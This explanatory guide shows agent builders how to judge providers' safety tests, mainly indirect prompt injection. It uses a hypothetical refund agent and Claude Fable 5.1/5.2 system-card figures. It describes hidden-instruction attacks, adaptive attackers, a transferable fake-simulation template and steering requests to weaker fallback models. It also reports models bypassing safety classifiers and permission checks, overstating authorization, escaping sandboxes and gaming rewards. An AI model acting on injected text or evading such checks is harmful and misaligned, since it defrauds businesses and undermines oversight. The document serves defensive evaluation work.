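# Checking a model provider's safety testing before building AI agents on its model

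## Who tests what when an agent is built on someone else's model

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over several steps as well as answer questions. Most organisations that run agents did not train the underlying model. They add their own instructions, tools and data to a public model, which is a general-purpose model that any customer can download or use through an online interface. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies behind those models test them for safety before release. An organisation that wants to give an agent access to its customers or its money has to work out how much it can learn from those tests.

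### One refund and the parties behind it

A hypothetical online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The shop is the builder, the organisation that makes an agent from a provider's model and is responsible for what the agent does. The provider is the company that trained and released the model. The host is the company whose servers run the model, which may be the provider or a cloud firm. The user here is the customer who writes in.

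When a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund on a broken kettle, the shop's software combines the email with the order record and a system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions, including its refund policy. It sends these to the host, where the model runs. The model returns a request to call the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. The shop's software checks the request against the shop's limits, issues or declines the refund, and sends the outcome back to the model, which either asks for another action or drafts a reply. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same loop and divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Of these four parts, the provider has trained only the model.

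| Party | What it controls in the refund agent | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, the model's versions, its own safety tests and protections | The shop's refund policy, payment limits and order records |
| Host | The servers, the settings the model runs with, any filters on its service | What happens in the shop's systems after the model requests a refund |
| Builder | System prompt, tools, data, permissions, points where a person must approve | How the provider trained the model, and tests it did not publish |
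| User | The wording of the email and anything attached to it | Nearly everything behind the reply |

Real agents often involve more parties than this, such as the payment company whose software carries out the refund. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, the organisation that deploys the agent remains accountable for its actions however many parties are involved. IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection in contracts, and to ask outside suppliers for disclosures and for features such as logs of every tool call. If a supplier cannot offer these, the organisation should look for another supplier or narrow the agent's job, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

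### What the provider's tests measure

Providers publish a system card with the model that reports their tests, the results and the known faults. Some of that testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Providers also put safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that block certain requests or inspect what a tool returns. A test with the safeguards on measures the model and the safeguards together, so its result may not apply when a host runs the model without them.

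The main worry for the refund agent is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A fraudster could write an ordinary complaint and add, in white text at the bottom, an instruction to send $900 to a different card. Ordinary software can keep data separate from commands, but language models have no such separation, as Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues explain in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025). The attacker exploits the same ability to follow written instructions that makes the models useful.

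Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of scenarios, in which the model does what the attacker wants. The two rates can differ widely. If each malicious email to a shop has a 1% chance of getting a refund, independently of the others, the rate per attempt is 1%, but someone who sends a hundred emails, which anyone can do, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one refund.

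An agent can also have a low harm rate because it lacks the skill to do the harmful task. For example, an agent that can't open the refund system will never pay a fraudster. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless task that needs the same skills, and scores an agent's safety only on the pairs whose harmless task it could complete. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless tasks and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky ones.

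### What the builder adds

Even if the system card is completely accurate, the provider tested the model without this shop's system prompt, refund tool, order database or payment limits, because the shop added them later. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way the parts of such a system affect one another and their effects add up.

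They analyze the cascade in two ways. In the component view, each part changes what the next part receives. One of their examples is a support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier reads the combined text as a mental health crisis. The model then receives a crisis plan and writes a crisis response, so a passing complaint leads to a formal report. The model did roughly what its input called for, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

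The stakeholder view concerns what each company can see and change. Each usually sees only the parts it manages, so when something goes wrong, it may be unclear who caused it and who should fix it. Staufer and colleagues found this split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. According to Neumann and Singh, downloading the model's parameters helps only partly, because the software around an open model can stay opaque. Testing the finished application from outside can reveal that the refund agent overpays, but not whether the cause is the prompt, the order data or the model.

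Neumann and Singh offer a way of thinking but no measurements. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) provide measurements in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They put the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first to each model alone and then to the same model inside five harnesses designed for scientific work. They subtracted the bare model's attack success rate, counted by request, from the agent's. An adaptive attack, which rewrites a request based on the model's previous answers, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the harnesses. For GPT-5.2, one harness raised the success rate of undisguised requests from 2% to 72%, counting a request as successful if any of three tries worked.

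The effect did not always go in that direction. One harness cut the adaptive attack's success against GPT-5.2 by 20 points, and with another, plain requests succeeded at or slightly below the bare model's rate for all four models. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness makes the difference. Their tests also differed from the refund agent's situation, because the person asking was the attacker, nobody hid instructions in an email, and an AI model judged which answers were harmful. But the bare model's score predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change, and that finding does apply to the refund agent. The shop would have to test its own agent to find out how its harness changes the risk.

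Few companies publish tests of that kind. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents in their index. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They warn buyers and regulators of "false assurance from model-only documentation". The index covers only public information, so some of these companies may hold unreleased results, and it makes sense for a prospective customer to ask for them.

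### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this argument earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on its context, which the model often lacks. Their main example is phishing. The email that lures a victim to a fake login page reads like any other email, and the harm lies in the page, which is not in the model's input. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all.

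The refund agent has a milder version of the same problem. A $400 refund is correct if the customer returned the goods and a loss if not, and the only way to tell is to check the shop's records. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering already takes this kind of context into account. For example, it assesses a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. They call this downstream safety. Safety work on the most advanced AI models is mostly upstream, meaning that it looks at dangers such as bomb-making instructions apart from any particular application.

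Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, and they do not call red teaming useless. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Prompt injection supports Cullen's side. The shop can restrict what a deceived agent does, but whether the model falls for the white text depends heavily on its training, which the provider controls. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models in the same simulated agents, and the best and worst models stayed much the same whether the system prompt was minimal or hardened. The main test of this view is how much models differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin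 and colleagues, reports attack success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5% across models in one public competition.

By contrast, *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 simulated workflows, found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one harness to another. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Bazinska and colleagues varied the prompt and added an AI judge, all within a single call to the model, while *HarnessRisk* changed the whole harness over several turns of work. Feng and colleagues add that the harness makes more difference to stronger models, and that weaker ones are vulnerable in any harness. So a provider's tests can help the shop rule out a bad model, but a good score does not show that the finished agent is safe.

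The shop also decides how much a successful attack can cost. If the refund tool can send only up to $20, and only to the original card, a 1% attack success rate is a nuisance. If the tool can send any amount to any account, the same rate could be ruinous. No system card covers this difference, because the shop sets the tool's permissions.

### Four questions for a provider's evidence

Before the shop relies on a test result, it needs to know whether the test covered the model it uses, whether the test is relevant to its agent, whether the result is credible and whether it is still current. A failure on any one of these can make the result worthless.

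Identity is about which model the tester ran, with which settings and safeguards. A score for the provider's own service with safeguards on fails this check if the shop uses another host that lacks them. Published comparisons can mix models tested with and without safeguards. Bazinska and colleagues point out that the closed models in their ranking typically came with their providers' guardrails, while the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were tested without any.

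A test is relevant if it resembles the agent's job. A near-perfect record of refusing chemistry questions isn't relevant to a refund agent, whose trouble will come from emails about kettles. A mismatch in how text reaches the model is harder to spot. A shop's software might pass the customer's email to the model as the user's own message, or as a document that a tool has fetched. Bazinska and colleagues classify attacks through these two routes as direct and indirect, and found that a model's security varies with the type of task under attack. The shop therefore needs to know how the attack text reached the model in the provider's test, and whether its own software delivers emails the same way.

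A safety test's credibility depends on who ran it and whether anyone else can check it. A claim that a model resists 99.9% of attacks is not credible if the provider does not say how many attacks it tried, who devised them or what counted as success. Anthropic, itself a provider, wrote in April 2026 that companies test their agent systems by their own methods and that none of those tests are independently verified. A builder can reasonably ask for the method and the number of attempts, even if the provider has good reason to keep the attacks private.

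A result is current if it still holds. A figure from February is out of date if the provider replaced the model in May, even if the new version kept the old name. The shop can also make a result out of date, for instance by giving the agent a second tool that changes delivery addresses. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the whole agent again whenever the model, the system instructions, the available tools or the logic connecting them change. To do that, someone has to notice the change. In one of IMDA's case studies, the professional services firm PwC Singapore makes a single internal team responsible for watching for model changes and puts every update through its ordinary change-management process.

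## Reading a system card as an agent builder: Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, but a builder may need only ten of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages on topics from biological weapons to benchmark scores. Section 5.2 covers indirect prompt injection, the main worry for the shop's refund agent. Anthropic reports how often attacks succeeded, by attempt and by scenario, with protections on and off, and which model answered the requests, so readers can check its conclusions against its numbers.

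Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with its own system card. The 5.1 figures are still useful for learning how to read such tests, but a builder now choosing a model needs the injection figures from the 5.2 card.

### One model under two names

Anthropic offers the same trained parameters under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 for organisations it has vetted and Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone else. Fable has stricter classifiers, which block risky requests about hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's products, an older model answers instead, which is called a fallback. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the hacking requests and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology requests.

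Anthropic introduced fallback with Fable 5 in June 2026. It first planned to lower the quality of answers, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at building rival models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the company dropped the plan after a day of protest and instead chose to downgrade those requests openly to Opus 4.8. Users now get a message when the older model is answering, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!* (2026). When an agent runs unattended, such as one that processes refunds overnight, nobody is there to read that message.

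The classifiers also react to harmless requests. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer, so Anthropic had changed the system's behavior within days without changing the model's name. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards.

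Fallback affects the quality of work as well as safety. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking firm found that the parameters had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For the 5.1 release, Anthropic published scores for Fable and Mythos side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks that involved no hacking.

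Even a provider can mix up the names "Mythos" and "Fable". Two days after publishing its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Because a card can change after publication, a builder that keeps one as evidence should save the copy it relied on, with the date.

### How the attacking program works

The simplest test for prompt injection runs known attacks against each new model, but a model can do well on it and still fail when an attacker rewords one of the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time, although their designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason to use adaptive tests, in which the attacker learns from its failures.

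For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an attack program made by the AI security company Gray Swan. Shade searches through many versions of an attack, learns by reinforcement (training that rewards successful attacks) and draws on human testers' insights. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran Shade, without further training, against the newest models on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 per model.

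In one respect, this test is harder than real life because the attacker has practised on the same scenarios it uses. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how their target works and risk detection every time they try again.

Both points are weaker for the refund agent. Anyone can email the shop, and the reply shows a fraudster whether the attempt worked. If the shop built its agent from a widely sold template, a fraudster can buy the same template and practise attacks on it. Repeated attempts raise the risk of detection only if someone at the shop is looking for them.

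The test is easier on the model in another respect, because Shade never trained against Fable 5.1. An attacker who did might find weaknesses that the older models lacked, so a determined attacker might do better than Shade did.

### Four tests of Fable 5.1

Besides the two coding tests, Anthropic reports a test of computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would, and a test of browser use. Here, "probes" are classifiers that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. "Auto mode" adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

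| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without probes | Success with added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 (probes) |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 (probes) |
| Browser use, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 (auto mode) |

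The gap between the two coding rows comes mainly from the attacker. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose about sixfold. It rose even more for other models. Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding, but far less safe against the second, with 90.93%. Both figures are for Opus 5 with thinking on, meaning it reasons at length before answering. A builder who compared the two models on the first test alone would have picked the one that did far worse on the second. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

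The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario also measure different dangers. If every attempt in the first coding test had the same 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have survived 200 attempts about four times in a billion. Nine of the 40 scenarios did survive, so the successes must have been clustered, with some scenarios very easy to break and others hard. An average over the 40 coding scenarios is therefore little help in judging which kind a particular agent resembles.

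Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate of any model Anthropic tested with probes on. But the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. Probes would help a shop that blocks a sender after one suspicious email, and would do little for one that lets the sender try 200 times.

Fable 5.1 resisted attacks much better in computer use, where Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. In February, VentureBeat reported the opposite pattern for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time, while in computer use without safeguards the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Agents that operate screens are therefore not generally safer than agents that write code. Results depend on the combination of model, environment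 and attacker, so a builder can't assume that a result from one environment applies to another.

In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that professional red teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It ran each one ten times in 110 environments that no model had seen in training, inside its product Claude Cowork. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked, which is less open to dispute than a human or AI judge's decision. Without protection, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, and with auto mode on, none did.

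That zero is good news for Cowork customers, but nobody had adapted these attacks to auto mode. They are the kind of fixed collection that Anthropic warns against a few pages earlier, and *The Attacker Moves Second* is largely about defenses that did well until someone tuned an attack to them. Anthropic also checked the 29 successes by hand and rated all of them low in severity. A shop would want to know what that rating covers, since a provider might count a wrongly paid $400 refund as minor.

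### Which model was answering

In the first coding test, Anthropic found that 95% of the valid responses came from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1, because text about code and exploits kept setting off the cyber classifier. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. Dividing the overall success rate by that share gives a success rate of roughly 89% on the requests Opus 4.8 handled. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

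So the 9.26% reported for Fable 5.1 mostly measures Opus 4.8. A builder has to rule out other explanations for the zeros before concluding that Fable 5.1 itself resists these attacks almost perfectly.

Chance doesn't explain the difference. When independent trials produce no successes, the highest plausible true rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. That is about 0.8% for 369 requests and about 0.1% for 2,826, both far below the rates for Opus 4.8.

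A more serious possibility is that the requests Fable 5.1 answered were easier to resist, because the classifier routes requests by their content. An attack full of hacking vocabulary goes to Opus 4.8, while a blander and possibly weaker one stays with Fable. This could explain the entire result of the first test. The 369 direct requests amount to less than two scenarios' worth of attempts, and no attack succeeded in nine of the scenarios, so all 369 could have come from those nine.

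The second test is better evidence. Opus 4.8 resisted every attack in only two of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt was one request, which fits Anthropic's totals, those two scenarios supplied at most 400 requests. At least 2,400 of the direct requests therefore came from scenarios in which the same attacker got past Opus 4.8 at least once, and Fable 5.1 resisted all of those requests. The wording of the attacks may still have differed between the two groups, but easy scenarios can't explain the result.

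Gray Swan trained its attacker, Shade, on earlier Claude models, so Shade's attacks may also work better against an older model like Opus 4.8 than against Fable. The browser test results fit this explanation. Anthropic's percentages imply that attacks developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded in about one in six of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8, its near relative, and in fewer than one in a hundred of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Attackers who trained against Fable 5.1 from the start might narrow that gap.

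Attacks on Fable 5.1 itself accounted for one of the two successes in computer use, eight of the 29 in the browser test, and four of the five on the shared benchmark that Gray Swan runs for many companies' models. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests was against the fallback model, but that is correct only for the two coding tests.

Sending identical requests to both models with the classifiers off would settle the matter. As its models grew more capable, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so they can't run this comparison. Anthropic could run it in-house, and a large customer could reasonably ask for the result.

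An attacker may be able to choose which model handles a request. If words about hacking send a request to Opus 4.8, a fraudster can add them to a complaint about a kettle so that a weaker model reads it. Anthropic didn't test whether attackers can do this on purpose. But in the stronger coding test, the attack text and the coding context together sent most requests to a model on which the attacks nearly always succeeded. The shop should therefore log which model answered each request and treat a fallback during an ordinary refund as a warning sign.

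Fallback also makes one card hard to compare with the next. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) gave the June card's coding figures as 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 9.70% for Fable 5 against the first Shade attacker. The September tests were the first to include fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests. If Opus 4.8 had still failed at its June rate, the combined rate would have been about 2%. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the attacker, the scenarios or the settings, unless Opus 4.8 does worse as a stand-in than on its own. A builder can't read the two cards as a trend and should ask for the old and new models' results on the same test.

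### What reaches a builder on the bare interface

The shop's own software calls the model through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) or another host, not through Claude Code or Cowork. Several of the protections described in the card are part of Anthropic's products, so the shop can't assume it gets them.

Anthropic says the probes run "across many of our products". Auto mode is the default permission setting in Claude Code and is available in every product that uses Anthropic's connectors for the Chrome browser. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so no Cowork customer has the configuration that produced the browser result without them. That result is closer to what a builder gets from the bare interface, although the test still included Cowork's own instructions and tools. The shop should plan with the figures without probes unless Anthropic confirms in writing that probes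 run on the shop's account.

The system prompt is another protection that belongs to the product rather than the model. On the ordinary tests of harmful requests, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, but a model called through the API starts without them. Anthropic publishes the claude.ai prompt, so a builder can borrow passages from it, but would have to test them together with its own instructions.

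The blocking classifiers do reach API customers, but a blocked request looks different there. According to claudekit, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the API returns a "refusal" marker with the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. Software that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a finished job. The customer might get an empty reply, or the order might go unprocessed without anyone noticing.

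Which of Anthropic's figures are relevant depends on what the software does after a refusal. If it sends the request to Opus 4.8, the builder has recreated the fallback, and the 9.26% and 56.87% figures are the nearest match for a coding agent. If it stops and passes the case to an employee, the attack ends there, and only the requests that Fable 5.1 answers itself remain a risk. Stopping would have interrupted most of the requests in Anthropic's coding tests, but those tests consisted of attacks. By thezvi's estimate for Fable 5, perhaps one ordinary query in twenty would stop, and emails about kettles should set off a cyber classifier less often than that. Stopping looks like the better choice for a refund agent. Before relying on it, the shop should confirm that neither Anthropic nor its host switches models automatically on its account.

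The refund agent reads emails and calls tools. It doesn't write code, move a mouse or browse the web, so "tool use" is the closest match among the four kinds of environment Anthropic distinguishes. None of the adaptive tests in the card covers tool use. The only figures for it come from Gray Swan's shared benchmark, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. The 56.87% from the coding test can't be used to predict results for the shop's agent, but it is a good reason to ask Anthropic for an adaptive test on tools.

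### Weak points in the testing that Anthropic reports

The card also corrects an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" had used thinking. Anthropic had changed the API for its newest models to turn thinking on by default, and the testers had left the setting blank. The error affected both the coding and the computer-use results.

Turning thinking on or off can greatly change how often attacks succeed. On computer use, with no probes, 0.18% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. On the first coding test, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with thinking (0.3%) than without it (0.15%). Fable 5.1 always thinks, so this choice doesn't arise. But a company that turned off thinking on Opus 5 to save money would have found the wrong figure in the older cards. It could also make the testers' mistake in its own software by leaving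 the setting blank and assuming that means off.

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card. The injection tests are a partial exception. Gray Swan built and trained Shade, ran the shared benchmark and caught the labeling error, though the browser test is Anthropic's own. In-house tests are still useful, and an outsider could hardly have split the results by which model answered without Anthropic's help. But an outside party had to find the mistake about thinking, and outside evaluators also caught the recent cases in which Claude models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic says its internal evaluations missed those cases and that it wants to learn more about what such evaluations will and won't catch.

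The company also names gaps in its automated behavioral audit, in which an AI system puts the model through many simulated situations and looks for misconduct. Coverage is relatively thin for situations with several agents and for very long tasks, which are conditions in which many builders want to use agents. A shop might have one agent read the complaint, a second check the order and a third issue the refund, or have a single agent work through a month's backlog. A reassuring audit result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in such a shop than in one whose agent answers a single email at a time.

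### Obedience, honesty and shortcuts

Even without a prompt injection, an agent can go wrong, either because the user asks for something harmful or because the model cuts corners. Results on both are spread across other parts of the card.

Anthropic tested whether the model refuses malicious users by giving it 61 harmful requests in Claude Code, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones that touched on security. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards used in production. The model refused 90.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission, it refused 85.71% and carried out the rest, about one in seven. Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The tests cover fairly blatant misuse, so they may not show how well the model would catch refund fraud, where the request looks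 like any other customer's.

An audit result closer to the shop's problem is that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A customer can make such a claim without any hidden text, by writing "your manager already approved this on the phone." The shop can avoid depending on the model's judgment by having software check the shop's records for the approval before the refund tool runs.

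Anthropic also found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had completed a task, ignore explicit constraints or invent inputs. False reports of finished work are a safety matter for an agent. If the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone out when the payment tool failed, the customer waits and the shop's records are wrong. The improvement is relative to older models, so the shop should still check the agent's reports against the payment system's log.

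Other findings are less encouraging. When a system prompt asked the model to state something it knew was false, it complied more often than recent Claude models did if it judged the harm to be low. A builder could ask for a lie without meaning to, for example by telling the agent to assure customers that "refunds always arrive within two days." On factual questions without reference material, the model admitted ignorance less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A refund agent should therefore look up the return deadline instead of answering from memory.

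Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such events made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An agent that handles 10,000 emails a month may call the model several times for each one, so a rate just under 0.01% could mean a few such events a month. The shop's real rate could be higher or lower, because Anthropic's staff give the model different work.

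During reinforcement learning, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded this model for guessing login credentials, and it then broke rules in related ways in environments not used in the training. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. A builder whose agent may encounter a login screen should give the agent an account with limited permissions and restrict login attempts.

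### What Fable 5.2 changes

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), so older models handle some customer requests.

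In early testing in Anthropic's own products, the classifiers made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. The change could raise or lower the success rate of prompt injection. If Fable resists attacks better than Opus 4.8, sending it more of the requests should lower the rate. If the Fable 5.1 zeros came partly from the classifier removing dangerous requests first, some of those requests will now reach Fable, and its own rate will rise. The first place to check is the November card's coding results, split by answering model. However, Anthropic measured the 60% drop on ordinary use, and the classifiers may treat attack text differently.

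The evidence on shortcuts is better. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, where most tasks were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, which builders should worry about. The result calls for caution, though. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that, by one of Anthropic's measures, the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped its choices in 43% of audit transcripts. On harmful requests, thezvi noticed some decline in the 5.2 results, though most of the scores remain very high.

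Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR as outside testers of Fable 5.2 before its release. The model is available from Anthropic and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A builder using one of these cloud providers should ask it which classifiers run on its service, what happens to a blocked request and whether injection probes are available. The builder should also ask Anthropic for an adaptive test of tool use, with separate results for each model that answered, and for notice when the classifiers change. Anthropic already breaks results down by model, so providing that breakdown should take little extra work.

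## One outside test, many models: the indirect prompt injection benchmark

Anthropic's adaptive tests compare Claude models with one another. A builder choosing between providers needs someone to run the same attacks against every candidate model, preferably someone who sells none of them. Gray Swan, which makes the Shade attacker, does this with its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. It created the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers.

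### Paying strangers to break agents

The attacks come from public competitions. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In that competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Its successor ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for jobs such as online shopping and finance in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen in eight.

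Each scenario starts in the middle of a conversation. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the inbox contains a marketing email whose text the attacker can write. The attacker has to make the agent mark an important message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios an AI judge also checks whether the agent's reply conceals what happened, and the attack counts only if it passes both checks.

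The rule about concealment makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user might spot the trouble and undo it. It matters much less for a refund agent that works overnight, because the refund goes out whether or not the reply mentions it. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model took the harmful action, concealed or not. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply also satisfied the judge only about 24% of the time, so its success rate of 0.5% per attempt implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same correction turns a success rate of 8.5% into a harmful-action rate of about 16%.

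Unlike a real fraudster, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But they got only one turn, so the competition did not cover gradual persuasion, where a customer reads the shop's reply and writes back. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so nobody could deliberately target a particular company. Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (Gray Swan excluded four others from a trial round) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%).

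### Choosing attacks that travel

Gray Swan turned the competition into a repeatable test by taking up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. It then ran all of them against the 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL.

In the reruns, the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a well-defended model exploits a weakness in how all these models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work on weak models. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and supplies a fake control panel, worked with minor edits in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

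For the version that Anthropic quoted in September 2026, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, spread over 37 scenarios. This lets testers evaluate a new model on the day it comes out, before anyone has attacked it. As a result, the test measures resistance to attacks that people wrote for other models.

### What fifteen attempts add up to

Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within one, ten and fifteen attempts. All the models used extended thinking. The last column of the table shows the chance of success that the one-attempt figure would imply if every attempt were independent.

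| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

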